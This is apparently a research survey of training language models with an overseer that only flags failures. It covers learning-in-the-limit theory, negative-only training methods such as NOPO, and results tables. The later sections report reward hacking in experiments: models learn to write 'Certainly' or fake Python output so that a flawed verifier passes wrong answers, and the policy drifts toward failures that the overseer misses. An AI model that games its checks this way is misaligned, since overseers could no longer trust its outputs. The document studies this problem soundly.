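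*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) restates the standard model, which Mark Gold proposed in 1967. A "language" here is any set of strings, and the learner has a list of candidate languages. An opponent secretly picks one and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each example, the learner guesses the language. The learner achieves **identification in the limit** if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes, though it isn't told when it has reached that point.

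Gold's learner sees only strings in the language. The same mathematics applies if the unknown set consists of failures and the examples are flags. We first assume that every flag is right and that the overseer eventually flags every failure.

Suppose there are two candidates for the set of failures. The narrow one contains programs that put unchecked user text into a database query. The wide one also contains programs that write user text to a log file, which may or may not be acceptable. As long as the overseer flags only programs with unsafe database queries, both candidates are consistent with the flags.

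*Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Dana Angluin gave in 1980 for finite lists like this one. The learner orders the candidates so that each set comes before any larger set that contains it, and guesses the first one that fits all the examples. Here it guesses the narrow set and switches if the overseer flags a program for writing to a log. If it started with the wide set and the narrow one was true, no flag could correct it, because everything in the narrow set is also in the wide one.

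When the examples are failures, a learner that starts narrow can accept behavior it should reject. If the wide set is the true one, the learner treats writing user text to a log as acceptable until the first flag for it arrives. The developer also cannot decide in advance how many flags are enough. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show this with two languages, one containing all strings and the other only those of even length. However many examples the learner asks for, the opponent can supply only even-length strings, which fit both languages.

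An endless nested list makes identification impossible. Let *F*₁ be the programs with the first kind of flaw, *F*₂ those with the first or second kind, and so on, and let *F*_all be the programs with any of these flaws. Suppose a learner could identify every one of these sets. The opponent reveals examples from *F*₁ until the learner guesses *F*₁, which it must eventually do because *F*₁ could be the answer. The opponent then adds examples from *F*₂ until the learner guesses *F*₂, and so on, making sure that every failure eventually appears. Over time, the opponent reveals all of *F*_all, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often and never settles on *F*_all.

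Angluin also worked out exactly which lists allow identification, and Zhao notes that the condition involves finite "tell-tale" sets. Each candidate must have a finite set of examples that no smaller candidate inside it contains in full. *F*_all has no such set, because any finite collection of its members fits inside some *F*ₙ.

### Generating acceptable outputs is easier

A model can stay within the boundary of what is acceptable without learning exactly where that boundary is. Kleinberg and Mullainathan set the learner an easier task than identifying an unknown language. It sees examples from the language and has to output a new string. It achieves **generation in the limit** if, from some point on, every string it outputs belongs to the language. They proved that a single algorithm can do this for every countable list of infinite languages, meaning any list whose members can be numbered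 1, 2, 3 and so on. This includes lists for which identification is impossible.

The algorithm outlined in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) builds a chain of candidate languages that fit the examples so far, each contained in the one before, and outputs a string from a candidate far along the chain. Eventually the true language is in the chain, and every later candidate is a subset of it, so their strings are safe to use.

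This theorem assumes the learner has examples of good outputs, which an overseer who can only flag failures can't supply. If flagged failures are used as the examples instead, the theorem shows only that a learner can come to produce new failures reliably. That might help a developer plant flaws, but it doesn't help the model avoid them.

A simpler argument, which uses half of Angluin's, shows that a learner can eventually give only acceptable outputs. Suppose the candidate failure sets form a countable list, and each leaves infinitely many outputs acceptable. After each flag, the learner picks the first set on the list that contains every output flagged so far, and gives a new output from outside that set. Its choice can only move down the list and can't move past the true set, so it eventually stops changing. The final set must contain every failure, because otherwise some flag would have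 ruled it out, so every output outside it is acceptable.

So flags alone can be enough for a learner to produce acceptable outputs, even when it can't identify all of them. But the set of outputs it learns to avoid may be far too large. If the learner settles on the wide set when the narrow one is correct, it will never write user text to a log, even though doing so is fine, and no flag will correct it. In an extreme case, it would avoid every substantive answer and produce only differently worded refusals.

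The argument also assumes that the overseer eventually flags every failure. If the overseer systematically misses some, the learner may settle on a set that leaves them out and could then keep producing them forever. A false flag can also do damage by ruling out the true set. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, found a similar fragility in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's setting. For some lists on which generation is otherwise possible, a single wrong example or omission makes it impossible.

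### What other feedback adds

Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that their algorithm also loses breadth in keeping its outputs valid, because it may draw them from a smaller and smaller part of the language. Kalavasis and colleagues asked whether a learner could avoid this. They proved that, for a large class of language models and most lists of candidate languages, a learner that sees only examples of valid strings can't achieve both validity and full breadth. If the learner also sees examples of invalid strings, it can achieve both for every countable list.

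Certified good outputs complement flags because they rule out candidate failure sets that are too large, while flags only rule out those that are too small. In the database example, no number of correct flags could rule out the wide set, but an expert could do so by confirming that a single program that writes user text to a log is acceptable.

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) studied a detector that has to decide whether a model someone else trained ever gives an incorrect output. They proved that this is as hard as identification when the detector learns only from correct statements, but possible for every countable list when it learns from statements labelled correct or incorrect.

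Incorrect examples are enough for this task. A detector can report "this model never fails" until the overseer flags something the model can output, then permanently switch to "this model fails." If the overseer eventually flags every failure, the detector ends up right whether or not the model fails. But before the detector switches, nobody can tell whether the model is sound or the overseer hasn't yet flagged one of its failures. If the overseer systematically misses every failure the model produces, the detector stays wrong forever.

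Correct examples can limit the number of bad outputs even if nobody flags the bad ones. In *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026), Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold consider a learner that sees a new correct example after each output. With *N* candidate languages, the learner can keep its total number of bad outputs to at most log₂ *N*, so at most nine for 1,000 candidates.

The algorithm gives each of the *N* candidate languages a weight of 1 and chooses the output accepted by candidates with the most total weight. When the correct example arrives, the algorithm discards the languages that don't contain it and doubles the weight of the remaining languages that would have rejected the algorithm's output. The total weight never rises above *N*, while the true language's weight doubles with every bad output, so there can be at most log₂ *N* bad outputs. For an infinite list, the number of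 bad outputs can still grow only logarithmically with the true language's position on the list, but the last bad output may come later than under earlier methods.

Bai and colleagues studied a learner that can ask whether a string belongs to the language and get a true answer. If it can ask only finitely many questions, it can generate from the same collections of languages as a learner that can't ask any. With unlimited questions, it can generate from more collections, and it can identify the language in any countable collection. These results concern what is possible eventually, so a single batch of expert answers could still save a lot of time. One-sided oversight can't replace the expert, however, because a pass is not a reliable "yes".

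## Train on the flagged outputs

Only a one-sided overseer's flags can be trusted, so a developer can train the model to make flagged outputs less likely, without training on the outputs that pass. Researchers first used this method for other purposes, such as stopping a model from repeating itself or making it forget private data. The main difficulty in every case has been that lowering the probability of a bad output raises the probability of others, and a flag doesn't indicate which others should become more likely.

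### Unlikelihood training

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ordinary training minimizes a number called the **loss**. For each token in human-written text, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token coming next.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, studied a model trained this way. When it always wrote the most likely next token, about 43% of the short phrases in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They added a second loss for any token *c* that the model should avoid:

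−log(1 − *p*(*c*))

This penalty is near zero when *c* is unlikely and grows without limit as *p*(*c*) approaches 1. In one version, a simple rule chose the tokens to penalize by finding repeated phrases in the model's own output. Fewer than 1,500 updates greatly reduced the repetition. The rule resembles a one-sided overseer because it can detect repetition, but text without repetition can still be nonsense.

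Welleck and colleagues always combined this penalty with ordinary training on human text, which showed the model what to write instead. A developer whose overseer can recognize only failures may have no certified good examples to train on.

The loss also works poorly when a flag applies to a whole output. Its gradient is roughly proportional to the output's probability, and long outputs have tiny probabilities. If a model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole output has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, so the penalty would have almost no effect.

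### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent avoids the tiny push by running ordinary training in reverse. It minimizes log π(*y*|*x*) for each bad output *y*. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) used gradient ascent to make models forget particular token sequences. As a side effect, forgetting just a few sequences sometimes improved the models' general abilities.

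Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested gradient ascent in *Negative Preference Optimization* by trying to make a model forget some of the 200 invented author biographies it had learned. The model's performance on everything else soon fell to zero, and it wrote gibberish. Even when it had to forget only 1% of the biographies, results were best at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. They call this catastrophic collapse.

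The cause lies in how a model turns scores into probabilities. It computes a raw score *z*, called a **logit**, for each option *v*, and then

*p*(*v*) = exp(*z*ᵥ) / Σ exp(*z*ᵤ)

where the sum runs over all the options. One step of gradient ascent lowers the logit of the penalized option *y* by η(1 − *p*(*y*)), where η is the step size. When *p*(*y*) is already close to zero, this is still almost the full η. Training keeps pushing just as hard after the model has stopped producing the output, and the loss has no lower limit at which to stop.

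### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues proposed a loss whose push fades. They started from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of a better and a worse output, and dropped the better one. For a bad output *y*, the result is

(2/β) · log(1 + (π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*))^β)

where π_ref is the reference model and the developer chooses β. The gradient of this loss is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by

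*W* = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model agree, so *W* is 1. As the policy makes the output less likely than the reference model did, *W* falls towards zero. With β at 0.1, *W* is 0.89 when the output is ten times less likely and 0.18 when it is ten billion times less likely. For an output of 1,000 tokens, the probability of each token has to drop by only about 2.3% to make the whole output ten billion times less likely.

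A smaller β makes the push fade more slowly, and as β approaches zero the method becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the model away from the original at a steady rate, while under their method the distance grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

In the experiment with invented authors, making the model forget 10% of them without badly damaging it also required ordinary training on the material to be kept. The bad outputs were also a fixed list, whereas the list changes with the model when an overseer flags the model's own new outputs. Xu and colleagues point out that suppressing one set of failures can lead the model to produce different ones, which training then suppresses.

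### Negative sample reinforcement

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained a model on its own wrong answers as it produced them. They split reinforcement learning into rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones, and tried each alone. Penalizing wrong answers, which they call negative sample reinforcement, minimizes the total probability of those answers.

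To see what this does to the other answers, consider a single choice among several options. Suppose the overseer flags option *y*, so the loss is *p*(*y*). Differentiating the formula for *p* gives

∂*p*(*y*)/∂*z*_y = *p*(*y*)(1 − *p*(*y*))

∂*p*(*y*)/∂*z*ᵥ = −*p*(*y*)*p*(*v*) for every other option *v*

Training moves each logit in the direction that reduces the loss. The flagged option's logit falls by η*p*(*y*)(1 − *p*(*y*)), and every other logit rises by η*p*(*y*)*p*(*v*), in proportion to that option's own probability. For two unpenalized options *a* and *b*, log(*p*(*a*)/*p*(*b*)) equals *z*_a − *z*_b, because they share the same denominator. One step therefore changes it by

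Δ log(*p*(*a*)/*p*(*b*)) = η · *p*(*y*) · (*p*(*a*) − *p*(*b*))

Whichever of the two was already more likely gains on the other. Nothing in the formula depends on whether either one is good.

In practice, the training algorithm samples outputs from the model and penalizes each flagged one at full strength, so the factor *p*(*y*) comes from how often the model produces *y*. The penalties for an output stop once the model no longer produces it, whereas gradient ascent on a fixed list has no such stopping point. Another advantage, noted by Zhu and colleagues, is that the factor 1 − *p*(*y*) protects tokens that the model is nearly certain of, such as ordinary grammar in a wrong solution.

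### Where the probability goes

In the previous section's example, 30% of answers were good, 50% were failures that the overseer flags, 18% were failures it misses, and 2% were empty. Ideal training with a KL penalty would keep the ratio of good answers to missed failures at 5 to 3, but negative sample reinforcement changes that ratio.

The table shows the effect of applying the update in very small steps until the flagged failures fall from 50% to 5%. The first two rows treat each group as a single output, and the second swaps the starting shares of good answers and missed failures. In the third row, the good answers are 30 different solutions with a probability of 1% each, while the missed failures are still a single shortcut.

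| | Good answers | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|
| **Good answers start at 30%, missed failures at 18%** | 72% | 21% |
| **Good answers start at 18%, missed failures at 30%** | 21% | 72% |
| **30 good solutions at 1% each, one shortcut at 18%** | 33% | 60% |

In the third case, the model starts with more good answers than missed failures and ends with far more missed failures. This happens because the update compares individual outputs, and the shortcut is more likely than any one of the good solutions. The method therefore works badly on a task with many valid solutions and one popular shortcut that the overseer misses, even if the model usually gets the task right before training.

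Unlikelihood training, gradient ascent and negative preference optimization would all produce the same mix of outputs by the time the flagged failures fall to 5%. With one flagged output, they push the logits in the same direction and differ only in strength.

In real models, outputs share parameters, so a penalty on one can directly affect others. *ResRL* (2026) analyses cases where penalizing wrong answers interferes with making correct answers to the same question more likely. A correct solution that shares most of its reasoning with a flagged one could therefore also lose probability.

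### Results on MATH

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, on the 7,500 training problems of a benchmark called MATH. The model attempted each problem eight times, and negative sample reinforcement used only the wrong attempts. They measured the result with **pass@k**, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. (The "pass" in this name means a correct answer, not one in which an overseer found no flaw.)

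To estimate pass@k for a problem, they sampled *n* answers, counted the *c* correct ones, and calculated the chance that *k* answers drawn from the *n* include a correct one:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With 4 correct answers among 16, pass@1 is 25% and pass@2 is 45%. The results on the MATH test problems were:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
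|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Penalize wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Reward correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |

Penalizing wrong answers improved single-attempt accuracy nearly as much as GRPO did. It also preserved the model's ability to find a correct answer within 256 attempts, whereas the two methods that reward correct answers reduced it.

The improvement seems to come from abilities the model already had. Qwen3-4B solved 94.5% of the MATH problems at the first attempt in the mode where it reasons at length before answering. Zhu and colleagues trained it with this mode off, and after negative sample reinforcement it reached 94.0%.

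*Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with different training problems and found a similar but weaker pattern. Across five mathematics benchmarks, average pass@1 was 48.6% with negative sample reinforcement and 48.7% with GRPO, up from 27.7% before training. With 16 or 256 attempts per problem, depending on the benchmark, the average was 77.4% with negative sample reinforcement and 76.6% with GRPO.

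Zhu and colleagues also found that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of training steps. The decline did not occur when they also gave correct answers a small reward, but an overseer that can recognize only failures can't identify the correct answers.

### Negative-only policy optimization

Xu and colleagues designed negative-only policy optimization (NOPO) for one-sided oversight. It has two safeguards. The first is the loss of Zhang and colleagues, whose push on a flagged output fades as that output becomes unlikely. The second is a weight on each problem equal to the share of the model's attempts that passed. If *G* attempts include *c* passes, the loss for the problem is

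(*c*/*G*) · (1/*G*) · Σ (2/β) · log(1 + (π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*))^β)

where the sum runs over the flagged attempts only. When 4 of 16 attempts pass, the weight is 0.25 and each of the 12 flagged attempts gets a quarter of the usual push. When none of the 16 pass, the weight is zero and the model doesn't change.

The second safeguard is needed because when every attempt at a problem fails, there is no better attempt to favor. Pushing down the probability of all 16 could raise the probability of any other answer, including worse ones. Without the weight, such problems would influence training the most. The next table shows the total push at the start of training, when each flagged attempt counts as 1 before weighting.

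| Passes out of 16 | Weight | Total push without the weight | Total push with the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 12 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 4 | 3 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

NOPO never directly rewards a pass, but its weight depends on the number of passes, which includes missed failures. Suppose a model can't solve a problem and 4 of its 16 attempts get past the overseer. The weight is still 0.25, and lowering the probability of the 12 flagged attempts makes the 4 missed failures more likely. The safeguard protects against pushing the model in an unknown direction, but training can still push it toward failures the overseer misses.

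### Results under one-sided oversight

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with the checkers described earlier for programs, logic puzzles and mathematics. Training ran for at most 150 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 16 problems per step. They then measured the results with a full test suite or answer key that was never used in training.

Averaged over five benchmarks, pass@16 for the 4B model was 46.9% before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after NOPO. For the 8B model, the figures were 44.9%, 48.3% and 52.1%. NOPO did better than GRPO in nine of the ten model-benchmark pairs.

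The exception was the 8B model on olympiad mathematics, where NOPO scored 0.45 points below GRPO. With the 4B model, it scored only 0.89 points above GRPO there. The checker catches fewer than one in ten failures in olympiad mathematics. On the programming and logic benchmarks, where checkers caught at least a third of the failures, NOPO led by 2.95 to 6.72 points. This makes sense, since a method that learns only from flagged outputs has little to learn from when few are flagged.

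The number of attempts matters a great deal when comparing the methods. These are the 4B model's results on two sets of programming problems:

| | | *k* = 1 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 16 | *k* = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CodeContests** | No training | 25.04% | 33.51% | 41.18% | 51.05% |
| | GRPO | 37.23% | 40.74% | 43.75% | 48.54% |
| | NOPO | 26.87% | 40.58% | 50.47% | 66.95% |
| **LiveCodeBench** | No training | 26.03% | 31.11% | 34.44% | 42.29% |
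| | GRPO | 29.40% | 33.07% | 36.17% | 41.71% |
| | NOPO | 25.33% | 33.72% | 39.61% | 50.86% |

GRPO is clearly better for a single attempt. It leads by more than ten points on CodeContests, and on LiveCodeBench NOPO does slightly worse than no training. The two methods are about equal at four attempts, and NOPO is far ahead at 512. With 512 attempts on CodeContests, the NOPO-trained model solved 40 of the 239 problems that the original model had not solved, and failed on only 2 that the original had solved.

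In these comparisons, Xu and colleagues tested the model on the same problems it had trained on, although it had never seen the full tests. They therefore also tested it on problem sets it had not trained on. After the model trained on CodeContests with NOPO, its average pass@16 on three other programming benchmarks rose from 23.7% to 29.5%. With GRPO, the average was 23.3%. This suggests that the model learned something general about writing programs from NOPO.

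Xu and colleagues also measured how much the weighting contributes by training the 4B model on the TACO programming problems with several negative-only methods. The last column gives the model's average pass@16 on three benchmarks it had not trained on.

| Method | TACO | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Negative sample reinforcement | 18.39% | 38.67% |
| Negative preference optimization | 17.82% | 38.53% |
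| NOPO | 19.52% | 41.44% |
| NOPO with the square root of the weight | 19.30% | 39.55% |
| NOPO with the square of the weight | 18.73% | 39.55% |

The original model averages 32.8% on the same three benchmarks, so about two-thirds of the improvement comes from penalizing flagged outputs and the rest from the weighting.

The safeguards don't make long training safe. With every method that relies mainly on penalties, including NOPO, a model that trains for too long may keep spreading its probability over more outputs. Xu and colleagues tracked this spread, called entropy, and evaluated the last version saved before entropy grew out of control. A developer would need to do the same.

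### Complete labels make the problem easier

Zhu and colleagues checked every answer against a known correct one, so any answer they didn't penalize was correct. If training moved probability from one wrong answer to another, they penalized the second answer as soon as the model produced it, so only correct answers could keep the probability they gained.

A one-sided overseer penalizes neither correct answers nor the failures it misses. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) overlooks this when it cites the result of Zhu and colleagues as evidence that suppressing errors is enough. It argues that as training eliminates incorrect answers, the remaining probability concentrates around correct ones. That follows if the overseer eventually flags every kind of error, but if it systematically misses one kind, the probability can concentrate on that kind instead, as in the popular shortcut example.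 The MATH results show that penalties alone can improve a model, but they can't show how well this works with an overseer that misses failures.

Xu and colleagues' experiments are better evidence on that question. They cover several levels of recall, and NOPO did better than GRPO even where most of the outputs that passed the checkers were bad. But the checkers were fairly simple, the models were small, and training lasted at most 150 steps, which limited the models' chances to find failures the checkers miss.

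### Someone has to pick the right answer

NOPO's biggest gains come when the model makes many attempts, but those gains are useful only if something can pick out a correct attempt. Xu and colleagues could count a problem as solved because they had the full test suites. A developer with a one-sided overseer knows which outputs were flagged, but not which of the others are correct.

The flags narrow the choice. Suppose a model writes 512 programs for a hard problem and 2 of them are correct. The public tests on CodeContests catch 92.4% of failures from a model trained with NOPO. At that rate, about 39 of the 510 wrong programs pass along with the 2 correct ones. A developer who picks one of these 41 programs at random has about a 5% chance of getting a correct one, compared with 0.4% without the tests. Under pass@512, the problem still counts as solved despite these low odds.

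If the developer will use the model's first answer, pass@1 is the relevant measure, and GRPO scored higher on it in both programming benchmarks. Pass@512 is relevant when a stronger check is available after training, such as a formal proof checker or an expert who can test a short list.

### Which flagged outputs teach the most

Penalizing an unlikely output can do more harm than good. Suppose a model chooses among four answers, and one step of gradient ascent with a step size of 1 penalizes either the least likely answer or the most likely one:

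| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% |
| **After penalizing D** | 68.3% | 25.3% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| **After penalizing A** | 43.9% | 44.2% | 10.8% | 1.1% |

Penalizing D lowers D's probability by less than one percentage point but raises A's by more than eight, and most of that gain comes from B and C. If B is the good answer, the penalty makes the model worse. Penalizing A makes each of the other answers more likely.

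*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the first pattern the squeezing effect and shows that it gets stronger as the penalized output becomes less likely. In *SPS* (2026), Huo, Wang and colleagues argue that it also limits exploration in reinforcement learning, because probability builds up on a few dominant answers.

Negative-only training tends to preserve variety, perhaps because it penalizes outputs the model has just produced, which are mostly ones it was likely to produce. Zhu and colleagues found that entropy stayed close to the original model's during negative sample reinforcement but fell quickly when they rewarded only correct answers. Training on old flagged outputs, or on another model's failures, would penalize many outputs that the current model was unlikely to produce, making squeezing more of a concern.

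Wang and colleagues try to prevent squeezing by controlling where the freed probability goes. When the model makes an error, their method raises the probability of up to eight other tokens, chosen because they were the most likely under the reference model. In their comparison, this increased average pass@1 to 50.7%, about two points above GRPO and negative sample reinforcement. They had complete labels and also rewarded correct answers, so it isn't clear how much the method would help with flags alone. The tokens it raises may also lead to failures that overseers miss.

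Some errors may deserve a stronger penalty than others. *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) increases the penalty on wrong answers that have become more likely during training. It multiplies the usual penalty by 1 + α log(1 + exp(*c*)), where *c* is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answer's tokens and α sets the strength. With α at 1, the multiplier is 1.69 for an answer that is as likely as before and 1.97 for one whose tokens have become about 65% more likely on average. Errors that have become more likely matter under one-sided oversight because the model may have been learning to produce them.

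*Beyond Variance* (2026) treats rare failures on easy problems as especially useful warnings and pairs them with rare successes on hard problems. A one-sided overseer can supply only the failures, because it can't certify successes. NOPO already favours such failures somewhat. If 15 of 16 attempts pass, the single flagged attempt gets 94% of the full push.

Di, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* that models learn more from convincing mistakes than from obvious ones. They trained a model to write solutions that look sound but reach a wrong answer, then used DPO to train other models to prefer correct solutions over these. The table gives average scores over seven benchmarks for models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

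| Model | No further training | Ordinary wrong answers | Convincing wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.43 | 38.86 | 39.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.14 | 28.28 | 32.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.53 | 24.01 | 24.77 |

The gains are small, around half a point or less, but training with ordinary wrong answers made all three models worse. Each wrong solution came with a correct one for comparison, so this was not negative-only training. If the finding carries over to negative-only training, it is a problem for one-sided oversight, because an overseer is most likely to miss convincing mistakes.

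Di and colleagues also trained the original Qwen2.5-7B without requiring the generated solutions to be wrong, so correct solutions could end up among the rejected ones. The model averaged 26.99 on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.53 with the requirement and 33.28 with no training. A developer who wants to give convincing failures extra weight should therefore have an adjudicator check those flags first, because a good answer flagged by mistake would get the extra weight too.

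## Decide how to treat outputs that pass

Negative-only training gives passes no reward. A developer can instead reward every pass in full, as GRPO does, or give passes a small positive weight. Rewarding a pass directly raises the probability of an output that may be good, while penalizing a failure leaves open which other outputs become more likely. This may be why GRPO did much better than NOPO on single attempts at CodeContests, where most passes were correct programs. The drawback of rewarding passes is that a missed failure gets the same reward as a good answer. Xu and colleagues argue that missed failures then become attractors, which keep drawing the policy towards them.

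How safe it is to reward outputs that pass depends mostly on why the overseer misses failures. It is fairly safe if the misses are random, but it can ruin a model that learns to produce failures the overseer misses.

### When misses are random

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed training with a verifier that makes random errors. They describe the verifier with a single number, known in statistics as Youden's index:

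*J* = flag recall − false-flag rate

The false-flag rate is the share of good outputs that the overseer flags. A perfect overseer has a *J* of 1, and one that flags good and bad outputs equally often has a *J* of 0.

A good output passes with probability 1 minus the false-flag rate, and a bad one with probability 1 minus the recall. If a pass earns 1 and a flag earns 0, good outputs therefore earn *J* more than bad ones on average. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which makes the gap in advantage *J*/σ. In a simple model with one good option and one bad one, the probability *p* of the bad option changes at the rate

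d*p*/d*t* = −η · (*J*/σ) · *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the direction. If *J* is above zero, the bad option dies out, and a smaller *J* only makes this take longer. If *J* is below zero, the bad option takes over.

Even the language model that checked its own olympiad solutions has a positive *J*. It flagged 12.5% of the bad solutions, and its precision of 95.8% means it flagged only about 0.5% of the good ones, so *J* is about 0.12. With 93.5% of solutions passing, σ is about 0.25 and the gap in advantage is 0.49, compared with 2 for a perfect checker. Although 46.3% of the passes are bad, learning would start in the right direction, at about a quarter of full speed. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, GRPO improved pass@16 on these problems by 0.7 points for the 4B model and 2.6 for the 8B model.

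Random misses also avoid the limit described earlier, that ideal training with a KL penalty can't change the ratio of good answers to failures that always pass. If the overseer catches each bad output some of the time, ideal training multiplies the ratio of good outputs to bad ones by exp(*J*/λ), which is a factor of 11 when *J* is 0.12 and λ is 0.05.

Experiments support the prediction about direction. Rad and colleagues trained a 3B model to write Python while flipping verdicts at random, and its accuracy on new problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when *J* was negative. But random errors can also lower the final result when training has a fixed budget. Gupta and Joshi report that missed failures did more damage than false flags at the same *J*. At a *J* of 0.3, models scored 14.6 when most errors were missed failures and 16.0 when most were false flags, compared with 20.8 without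 errors.

### Evidence that imperfect verifiers are good enough

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems. Each time a problem came up, they chose at random, with a set probability, whether to reverse every test result for the model's whole group of attempts. Reversing up to 20% of the groups lowered performance by less than one point on average, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two. At 40%, performance dropped substantially. The estimates are rough, with a 95% interval at 20% that runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

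Reversing a whole group turns each advantage *A* into −*A*, so if a share *p* of groups is reversed, the average advantage is (1 − 2*p*)*A*. At 20%, the model still receives 60% of the signal, which explains this tolerance. Errors that hit single attempts independently were more harmful. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when errors hit whole groups at the same rate.

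The same researchers also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30B verifier, close to the 0.900 from running the real tests, but only 0.704 with a 4B verifier. They say that their controlled errors do not represent persistent blind spots.

Cheap verifiers also did well on tasks without a definite right answer. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical, legal and financial questions, using various language models to score the answers against lists of criteria. Models trained with one cheap verifier, Gemma 4 26B, scored about one point lower on average than those trained with the best verifier, and grading cost 98.8% less than with frontier models.

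But not every cheap verifier works well for training. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B agreed with the frontier models about equally well, each with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.76. Gemma was among the best verifiers to train with, while training with Qwen3-8B left models worse than no training. Measuring agreement on a fixed set of answers therefore didn't show which of the two would be better for training. The frontier models also graded the trained models, so any mistakes that both they and Gemma miss would not show up in these results.

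### When the model can learn to produce the misses

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied systematic misses in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding them to an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with the perfect verifier. Each other run added one rule that made the verifier err, such as passing any answer that contained a certain word.

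They distinguish four outcomes. Training is *ideal* when the verifier makes almost no errors. In a *delay*, accuracy improves more slowly than in the ideal case but reaches a similar level. In a *plateau*, accuracy improves and then stalls well below that level, and in a *collapse* it eventually falls. The table shows single-attempt accuracy after training.

| Verifier error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
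|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Misses a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Flags right answers that use a common formatting symbol | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

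Systematic false flags did little harm because the models learned to avoid them. When the verifier flagged every correct answer written in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and kept improving.

Systematic misses were much worse. With "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word and then mostly did the sum correctly. But once every answer passes, all the advantages are zero, so the model stops learning. With "python", the models learned to write code and make up its output. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one made-up output was −33.054.

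The collapse is striking because this verifier never flagged a right answer, so *J* could not go below zero, and the theory for random errors rules out a collapse in that case. But the theory assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to pass. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a sum. In 95 it uses ordinary arithmetic and gets 20 right, and in the other 5 it writes Python and gets them all wrong. The verifier flags all 75 wrong answers from arithmetic but passes the 5 from Python, so *J* is 0.94. The average reward is then 0.21 for attempts with arithmetic and 1 for attempts with Python. Correct arithmetic also gets a reward of 1, but it is harder to learn than a habit of writing Python. As the habit spreads, recall falls, and so does *J*.

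### Why the initial error rate is a poor guide

To find out which blind spots lead to collapse, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo3-7B about 60 times, each time with a verifier that passed any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. The result depended largely on how often the phrase appeared before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. They measured the latter with the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to answers with the phrase.

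| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

"Let me verify" and "reason step by" were about equally correlated with worse answers. The model rarely used "let me verify" and learned to solve the sums without it. It used "reason step by" often enough for training to reinforce the phrase, and it ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

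Making the verifier stricter can make the result worse. One verifier passed wrong answers within a margin on either side of the right one, and training reached a plateau. When Egashira and colleagues made it reject all wrong answers on one side, it missed fewer failures at the start of training, but the trained models did worse. The verifier now rewarded mistakes in only one direction, which probably taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

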